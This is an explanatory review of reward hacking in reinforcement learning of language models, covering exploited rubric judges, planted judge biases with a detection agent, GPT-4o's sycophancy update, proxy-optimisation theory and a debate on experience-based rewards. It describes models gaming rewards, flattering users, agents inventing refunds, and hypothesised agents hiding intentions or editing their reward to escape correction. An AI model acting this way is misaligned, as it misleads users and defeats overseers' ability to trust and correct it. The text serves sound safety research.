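| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
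|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the exploitation rate under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation than its level, because a judge's random errors also produce new credits when the model has learned nothing. Even the rise could partly reflect a slowdown in genuine improvement, since errors then make up more of the new credits. But the rewards also diverged. In medicine, the weak judge's score kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. By the panel's score, training against the weak judge was still better than no training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters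 showed the same pattern, with the exploitation rate rising by about 25 points from the same starting level.

An outside benchmark gave similar results. HealthBench grades answers in medical conversations against physician-written rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical models on 1,000 of its examples with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates and fell to 0.277 by update 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report this as a loss of 25 per cent of the gain, but their published scores imply about 19 per cent. The model trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 after 350 updates, then stayed about level.

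The panel is a better reference than the weak judge, but it may not be better than the strong one. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, which measures agreement and weights passes and failures equally. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored just over 80 in both subjects, while the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors could therefore be the panel's errors, though requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes this less likely. Each set-up was also trained only once, so the results do not show how much training varies by chance.

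### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 incorrect credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0 per cent):** the criterion asks for several things and the response provides only some, such as two symptoms when the criterion asks for three.
- **Implied content (34.6 per cent):** the judge credits a claim that the response never states, or a main point that lacks the required reason or qualification, such as a recommended test with no explanation of why it is needed.
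- **Imprecise matching (29.4 per cent):** the response covers a related idea or the general topic but does not make the specific claim.

The judges were instructed to reject a criterion if any part was missing, except for lists of examples introduced by words such as "including", but they accepted partial answers. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training.

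### Deciding when to stop

The weak training judge's score was highest at or near the end of the run, so it could not show when to stop training. Because regular checks by three frontier models are expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues devised a signal based on the policy's own probabilities.

They give the policy a question together with its rubric and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds the same answers with and without the rubric:

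Δ = average per token of [ log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric) ]

This self-internalisation gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the policy is given the rubric. The gap shrinks towards zero as the policy learns to give such answers without the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking or widened again partway through.

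Over each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other. In the medical runs with a weak judge and policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's reward. Using the training judge's score instead lost 0.45 to 1.81 per cent, so the practical benefit was small in these runs.

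The method works only if seeing the rubric improves the policy's answers, which it did here. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the criteria, while training without them never brought it above 0.38. The gap measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it cannot detect anything the rubric leaves out.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final model from the strong-judge medical run. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without them, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

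| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2 per cent of their weight on things an answer should contain and 8.6 per cent on errors or content to avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs far more easily than all the ways an answer can be misleading or tedious. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

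The judges' instructions may account for part of their preference. Judges had to rate conciseness among other qualities, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The factual rating depended on the number of errors, so a longer answer could score lower even if each of its claims was equally reliable. That seems to be roughly what happened. As answers to a given question included more of the required content, they made more claims and more false ones, but the share of false claims hardly changed. More false claims may still be worse for a patient, but they don't show that the model became less accurate about each fact.

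The decline was also smaller on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5 per cent of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. But the training rubrics did not come from HealthBench, so this comparison does not prove that a more balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

A rubric can also be wrong about what a good answer says. Language models often write the rubrics, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily a dishonest answer can score well on them. Its 169 tasks ask for conclusions that the supplied documents do not support. One task asks for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, given as a single percentage without hedging. The documents contain no such percentage and report no trials of preventing infection. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that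 gave 20 of its 100 points for the answer "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant that the drug had no effect. Another 30 points required one number and no expression of uncertainty. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100, while an honest explanation that no number could be derived scored 36.

Qin and colleagues repeated this test with rubrics from eleven models. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer to maximise the score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded it. Another instance of Opus 5 compared the answer with a prepared list of claims that the evidence permits or rules out. An attack succeeded if the answer broke these limits and scored at least as high as an honest one. Over 150 tasks, attacks succeeded on 8 per cent of the rubrics by Opus 5 and 26 per cent of those by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other models in between. On 45 harder tasks, the range was 36 to 98 per cent, but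 the researchers had selected these tasks because attacks had already succeeded on rubrics from at least two of three models. No attack succeeded on these tasks when the rubrics followed the prepared list. When the researchers instead told three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence, attacks still succeeded on 22 to 49 per cent of the rubrics.

The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks for unsupported claims. For the same 45 attacks, with their scores fixed, the success rate was 33 per cent when Claude Opus 5 did the checking, 76 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test also involved no training. The attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training is usually given only the question and must find weaknesses by trial and error.

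### Planting a bias and watching training find it

In real training, it is hard to know which judge bias a model has exploited or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases to find out. One judge graded each answer against its rubric. A second judge looked for a chosen feature and, if it was present, added a bonus of 0.5:

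reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were particular words, a particular format, blessings, and the model's praise for its own answer. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench. They considered hacking to have begun once the bonus had raised the reward noticeably above the rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. Hacking began in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, perhaps because the model rarely produced them by chance.

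To explain the timing, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 updates. It divides the odds of the feature in successful answers by its odds in unsuccessful ones, so a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Update at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
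| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each dataset, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier start. A likely reason is that training reinforces a feature along with good work when the two often occur together. Six runs are too few to show how reliable this pattern is.

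Once hacking began, most features spread quickly. The special format spread more slowly, and Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66 per cent of attempts when told to, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features.

Hacking also reduced the model's gains from training. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Such a decline may not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the model trained without the bonus scored 8.5.

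Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. The agent is given the questions, answers, rubrics and combined scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears and narrows down when it became common. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 updates on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the hacking in three runs. The comparison used only runs with hacking, so it does not measure false alarms.

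These experiments show that a model can learn purely stylistic features when the reward favours them, but not how strongly real judges favour such features. The bonus was as large as the rubric score that Wang and colleagues required for a successful answer. Ordinary judges probably have several weaker biases at once.

### User ratings in a deployed product

A well-known failure in a released product involved user ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and telling them what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

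OpenAI's longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal (highlighted by Willison, 2025), which it said "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

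A weighted average shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.77 against 0.63. If that weight falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.68, so training favours flattery even though neither signal has changed.

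The pre-release checks shared some of the reward's weaknesses. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, and these also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off", but that the company released it because the A/B results were good. The testers had been told to consider tone and style, but not explicitly told to look for sycophancy.

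This is good evidence that a reward based on user ratings can contribute to a failure that reaches the public. It cannot show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### What the model overfits

The GPT-4o update and the planted biases involve tone and presentation. The rubric experiments mostly involve content that judges accepted too readily or that rubrics rewarded without checking whether it was true or useful. Mahmoud and colleagues' results for the strong-judge medical run make it possible to estimate the contribution of each type of criterion. Multiplying its share of the weight by the change in how often the model met it gives the last column:

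| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Contribution to total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, lists and topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Absence of errors or unwanted content | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.2 |

About three-quarters of the 13.5-point gain came from facts, lists and topics, and about 5 per cent from style. Disclaimers improved the most. They are partly presentation, because a model can add the same advice to consult a doctor to almost any answer.

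Length is harder to classify. Longer answers met more of the criteria for required content, but they also contained more claims, so the extra length was not just padding. Penalising length may not solve the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

The type of reward probably explains much of the difference. A thumbs-up applies to the whole answer, including its tone, whereas a rubric criterion is met when a particular fact or warning is present. Under a rubric, a friendlier tone earns little unless the judge is biased towards it, but another relevant-sounding sentence might earn a point. Rubrics can therefore reduce the reward for charm and still encourage long, incomplete or unreliable answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found these patterns through correlations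 and did not test the effect of changing the balance of the rubrics.

### From single answers to agents

Most of these experiments train or test models that write a single answer to a prompt. A judge has more opportunities to make the same errors when it grades an agent. If a criterion requires the agent to cancel a booking and issue a refund, the judge might see the cancellation and give credit for both. But an agent's tool calls leave a record that a judge can check, whereas a medical answer may contain no evidence that its claims are true.

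Work from 2026 has begun to address agents directly. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes two ways to make judges harder to exploit. ZeroGUI queries a judge several times about screenshots from each attempt and counts it as a success only if all the verdicts agree. WebRL trains its reward model on the policy's own trajectories, so that the reward model learns from new behaviour as it appears. The survey still lists robustness under sustained training as an open problem.

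*ARCO* (2026) introduces a method that writes criteria for individual steps and updates both the criteria and the scoring as the agent learns. Earlier rubric methods mostly used a fixed judge to score whole trajectories. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often agents exploit flaws in multi-step tasks such as data processing and file reconstruction. It also compares closely related models to see whether reinforcement learning is associated with more exploits, but it does not follow one agent as it trains against a judge. No published work yet seems to measure how a multi-step agent's exploitation rate changes during training, so it is unclear whether agents learn to exploit their judges faster or slower than the single-answer models did.

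## When does optimising a stand-in for the goal make things worse?

In several of the experiments above, training raised a score while the quality of the work fell. Economists and computer scientists have worked out conditions under which this can or must happen. Their results cover any score that differs from the goal, so they apply to success checks as well as to judgments. Each result rests on assumptions, only some of which hold for LLM agents.

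### Paying for one task when there are two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees whose work has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure well. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and communication. The critics thought a fixed wage would be better.

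In the model, the employee decides how much effort to put into each task, and the employer pays a fixed amount plus a bonus based on noisy measurements. The main version assumes that the burden on the employee depends only on total effort. More effort on one task then makes additional effort on the others more burdensome, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of the work well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for tasks that compete with it for effort.

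Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between doing the task (w) and making the report look good (s). The result is worth 4√w + √s to the customer, so a good report helps, but the task matters more. Without a bonus, the agent does what is best for the customer. The employer can measure only the report and adds a bonus of b√s for it. The agent then maximises 4√w + (1 + b)√s, which gives w/s = (4/(1 + b))².

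| Bonus b | Effort on the task | Effort on the report | Report score √s | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1.4 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 8.5 |

A stronger bonus always raises the measured score and lowers the value, because the task and the report draw on the same limited effort. If the agent had separate effort for the report, the bonus would improve the report without affecting the task.

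LLM agents have shared budgets, such as a maximum number of steps or tokens, so a longer write-up can displace another round of testing. But a false sentence about a refund takes very few tokens and need not displace any work. A judge may give the same score whether or not the agent did the work, in which case even a mild penalty for extra steps means the agent earns more reward by skipping it. The general form of the model allows for a similar problem, in which an employee influences a measurement through activities the employer does not want, such as manipulating the accounts.

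For a model, the equivalent of a fixed wage is a constant reward, from which it learns nothing. This is the best choice only if the starting model already does the task well and training on the available score would make it worse. Two of Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies may be more useful. One is to give easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could have a second model write the report from the record of tool calls. The other is to restrict what employees may do when their performance is hard to assess. A developer could block the refund tool until the agent has looked up the booking.

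*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also connects the design of AI rewards to this branch of economics. The analogy is limited because an employee weighs pay against effort, whereas training changes the model's behaviour directly, and effort matters only if the reward penalises it.

### Rewards that rank two policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, leave out effort and ask only how two reward functions rank policies. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected total reward under the true goal. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

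J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a goal are unhackable on a set of policies if the set contains no two policies π and π′ for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy but harms the goal. Ties are allowed, so a proxy can ignore some differences between policies and still be unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true value. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although those are worth twice as much to the owner.

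The proxy that ignores only the kitchen stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning just the attic on half of all days, and nothing on the other days, scores 0.5 on average under both the proxy and the goal. Cleaning just the kitchen every day scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the goal. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the goal score, which makes the pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are allowed, meaning those that may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

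The proof is easiest to follow for an agent that can choose between two policies at random before it starts and then keep to its choice. To rule out hacking, one policy must be best under both rewards, because otherwise the top policy under each would form a hackable pair. For the same reason, one policy must be worst under both. Rescale each reward so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Now take a policy that scores 0.9 under the proxy and 0.4 under the goal. An agent that uses the best policy 65 per cent of the time and the worst policy otherwise scores 0.65 under both. This is lower than 0.9 but higher than 0.4, so the mixture and the other policy form a hackable pair. To avoid this, each policy's rescaled score must be the same under both rewards. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it changes every policy's expected total by the same amount.

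Restricting the set of policies helps only in some cases. Considering only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because the agent can still vary all its action probabilities slightly within the set. With a finite set of policies, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this result, which requires that the policies do not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a non-constant proxy must either rank the policies exactly as the goal does or contradict that ranking.

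The refund example shows the difference for both kinds of reward. Suppose the proper refund is worth 1 to the airline and its customers, the unchecked refund 0.6, the honest failure 0.2 and the invented refund 0. Among these four runs, the end-state check produces ties but never reverses the order, whereas the judge ranks the invented refund above the honest failure. The check can also reverse the order when it compares agents that succeed at different rates. An agent that always issues the refund without confirming eligibility scores 1 on the check and is worth 0.6. An agent that always confirms eligibility, issues the refund in 90 per cent of runs and admits failure in the rest scores 0.9 on average and is worth 0.92.

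The theorem about stochastic policies does not cover LLMs. It assumes a set of policies in which the probability of every action in every state can vary independently. An LLM has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so changing its behaviour in one situation also changes it in others. Skalse and colleagues only partly analyse infinite sets of policies without this independence. A reward for LLMs can still be hackable, because a single pair of policies is enough to make it so, and the refund agents are such a pair.

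A hackable reward also does not necessarily lead to hacking. The definition requires only that a harmful change exists, and training may never find it. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a valuable policy with a low proxy score that training would never produce. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict and applies it to just two policies, the best one under the current reward and a reference policy, which makes it much easier to meet.

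### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove conditions under which optimising a proxy that omits some of what matters is certain to do harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

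They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The system is rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality. As it shifts resources towards them, the total rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If it continues, the rewarded attributes reach 7.1 each, the others fall to zero and the total drops to 14.1, less than at the start. The proxy score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

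The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can become negative. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns what happens when omitted attributes can fall much further. For any incomplete proxy and any level of value, however low, optimisation eventually pushes value down to that level if three conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
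- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The robot keeps optimising towards the highest possible proxy score.

LLM agents only partly meet these conditions. Some attributes do compete. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model became less concise as it covered more of the required content. Honesty doesn't compete in this way, since telling a customer the truth takes no resources away from issuing the refund. Developers also stop training long before the proxy reaches its maximum. How far an omitted attribute can fall depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can delete a company's records could do much more damage than one that can only answer in chat.

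Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to keep the omitted attributes at their current values, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has listed those attributes. The other is for the person to revise the proxy regularly, so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. Small steps then improve the true value, provided that the robot wastes no resources and the person can respond quickly compared with how fast the robot changes the world. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that the robot must not hinder the person from changing the objective.

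### Staying close to the starting model

A developer cannot list everything that a reward omits, but can penalise the policy for departing from the model it started as. The usual objective is

maximise E[U] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where U is the proxy reward, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model learns from answers that the starting model or a similar one produced, so one would expect it to be most accurate on such answers.

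*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward, but requires this only for the states and actions that the starting policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the starting policy earns. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as people drive normally. But a policy trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so cars on the motorway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

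If r is the correlation under the starting policy, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true reward R and the proxy P, then

ΔR/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here ΔR and ΔP are the changes in average true and proxy reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from the old policy's. It is zero if nothing has changed and very large if the new policy often does what the old one rarely did.

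Suppose that 100 runs of a starting agent contain 80 proper refunds, 18 honest failures and 2 invented refunds. A judge gives 1 to any run in which the agent claims to have made the refund, and 0 otherwise. Its scores have a correlation of 0.94 with actual refunds. Treating each run as a single action, we can compare two trained agents that both get a perfect score:

| Agent after training | χ² | KL divergence | Lowest change in refunds the bound allows | Actual change |
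|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes a proper refund | 0.25 | 0.22 | +12.5 points | +20 points |
| Always invents a refund | 49 | 3.9 | −84 points | −80 points |

The penalty separates agents that the judge cannot tell apart, because the starting agent rarely invented refunds. This protection disappears if the starting agent often invented them. With 50 proper refunds, 25 honest failures and 25 invented refunds, the correlation falls to 0.58, and the bound no longer guarantees an improvement even for the agent that always makes a proper refund. Since Advani found false success in over a third of failed customer-service runs, a developer can't assume that the starting model is a safe reference. The bound also gives no guarantee for actions that the starting policy never takes.

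The usual penalty can also fail in long tasks, because it compares the probabilities of actions at each step, and a small change in these can lead to very different states later. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the starting policy, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

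Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty, measuring the true reward separately. On the insulin task, the starting policy scored −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to −599.0. The usual KL penalty on action probabilities gave −73.4, the χ² penalty on states and actions gave −47.6, and training directly on the true reward gave −43.4. The penalty results are for the best strength in each case, which the researchers needed the true reward to identify. A developer who has only the proxy would have to estimate the right strength. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the theoretical strength as σ_P√(1 − r²), but calculating this also requires knowing how well the proxy correlates with the goal.

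For a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising states. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two methods to differ for LLM agents that hold long conversations or use tools. One unusual tool call can change everything that follows, so the results on long tasks are probably the better guide for agents, although none of their environments involved an LLM using tools.

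### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can also fail because of how the reward model's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, they prove that there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. If the true value is light-tailed, so that extreme values quickly become rare, such policies are hardly better than the starting policy.

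The trick is to produce extreme answers, but only occasionally. To add about 10 to the average reward, a policy can give answers that score above a threshold t with probability 10/t. Suppose the starting model exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case:

| Threshold t | Share of answers above it after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
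|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty almost vanishes as the errors become rarer and larger. The policy cannot avoid the penalty this way with a light tail, because the divergence stays near 10 however high the threshold is.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score. If 1 per cent of answers had used the best text they found, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not search all possible texts, and the two models are small by current standards.

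Many agent rewards, including success checks and rubric scores, avoid this failure because they have a maximum. But they also have a minimum, so a failed refund and a deleted database would both score 0. The reward would then discourage both equally, even though deleting the database is far worse.

A reward with light-tailed errors can also fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors depend on the quality of the answer. For instance, if a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers, selecting for very high scores will favour mediocre answers that it overrates over excellent ones. Style creates this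 dependence whenever a confident tone raises the score of a wrong answer more than that of a right one. Independence is therefore a poor assumption for judges of agents, so the proof gives developers little reassurance.

### Could rewards come from the world instead?

If human judgments are the source of the errors, one response is to rely on them less. In "The Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world, such as costs, error rates, exam results or health data. A single measurement would not suit every request, so a neural network would choose and combine measurements according to what the user wants. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Developers would adjust the network using users' reports of how satisfied they were,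 so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement-learning agents, agrees that such agents may be built but argues that the plan in “The Era of Experience” would not make them safe. One of his objections is that the measurements used as rewards are still proxies. If the reward counts steps recorded by a wearable tracker, an agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. A more capable agent could force the user to exercise, or drug the user to increase recorded sleep.

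Byrnes also argues that a good reward function would not be enough. Agents of this kind choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Normally the actual reward corrects the estimate afterwards. But if the plan is to copy the agent to another computer or to edit the reward function, the correction comes too late.

Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as a way to identify and correct misalignment. In the paint shaker example, the user would notice that their fitness had not improved and report dissatisfaction, and the reward would change. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, and like that remedy it works only if the user notices the problem in time and can still correct it. Byrnes accepts that developers can find and fix such faults today by training an agent, observing it and adjusting the reward.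 He expects this to fail once agents plan well enough to see correction as an obstacle and avoid it, for example by hiding their intentions.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether feedback will still work on much more capable agents. Byrnes supports his prediction with reasoning and analogies to people, not with experiments on such agents. His argument concerns future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger role. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the post, he writes that he expects developers to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without new ideas, since a reward can discourage flagrant lying and cheating just as it can encourage correct answers in mathematics.

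For current agents, the feedback itself is the weaker point. Silver and Sutton make user satisfaction the top-level objective, so it again depends on human judgment, with the faults described earlier. A customer who believes in a refund the agent made up may report being satisfied, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that user ratings can reward flattery. Measurements help most when they can contradict the agent's account, as a bank statement would in the refund case, and less when the user's rating determines which measurements count and the user hasn't looked at them.

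## Can written feedback be used without reducing it to a score?

Training usually reduces a grader's written critique to a single number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two critiques that might both become 0.8: "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos". The first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading, but GRPO would give them the same advantage. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives a similar example: a judge wants more cherries in a cake but records only "4/5", so the baker may have to bake many more cakes to find out what was missing.

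Several recent methods use written feedback without reducing it to a score. Some use the text to update the model's parameters, while others leave the parameters unchanged and revise the model's output, prompt or stored instructions. The source of the feedback also matters, because a confident tone can change a critic's opinion but not the result of a test.

### Asking for good feedback

Luo and colleagues train a feedback-conditional policy, which learns to produce a response given both the instruction and the feedback that the response received. Training looks for the parameters θ that

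maximise E[ log π_θ(o | x, c) ]

where x is the instruction, o is a response from the starting model and c is the feedback on it. The formula contains no reward. A poor response becomes more probable, but only when the model is also given the poor critique that the response earned. Afterwards, a user puts a favourable critique in front of a new instruction, and the model writes the kind of response that tends to earn it.

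With enough data, the trained policy approaches

π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

where π₀ is the starting model and p is the chance that response o would receive feedback c. Luo and colleagues show that, for a favourable critique, this policy also maximises the average of log p(c | x, o) minus a KL penalty for leaving the starting model. The chance of praise therefore acts as a reward, although nobody has to calculate it.

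In a second stage, the model writes responses with a favourable critique in the prompt, and the critic reviews them again. If a response meant to earn praise gets a complaint, the model trains on it together with the complaint.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, and all the feedback was the opinion of another model, GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also scored each response, and the researchers used these scores to train a comparison model with GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent after the first stage and 38.7 after the second, compared with 38.4 for GRPO. On three tests of general reasoning, the method scored 47.8 and the best score-based method 47.5. Training on written feedback therefore did about as well as training on scores, but not clearly better.

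The procedure still relied on scores. For the first stage, the researchers used a correctness check to pick one right and one wrong response to each problem. They then used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as favourable.

### Learning from a copy that has read the feedback

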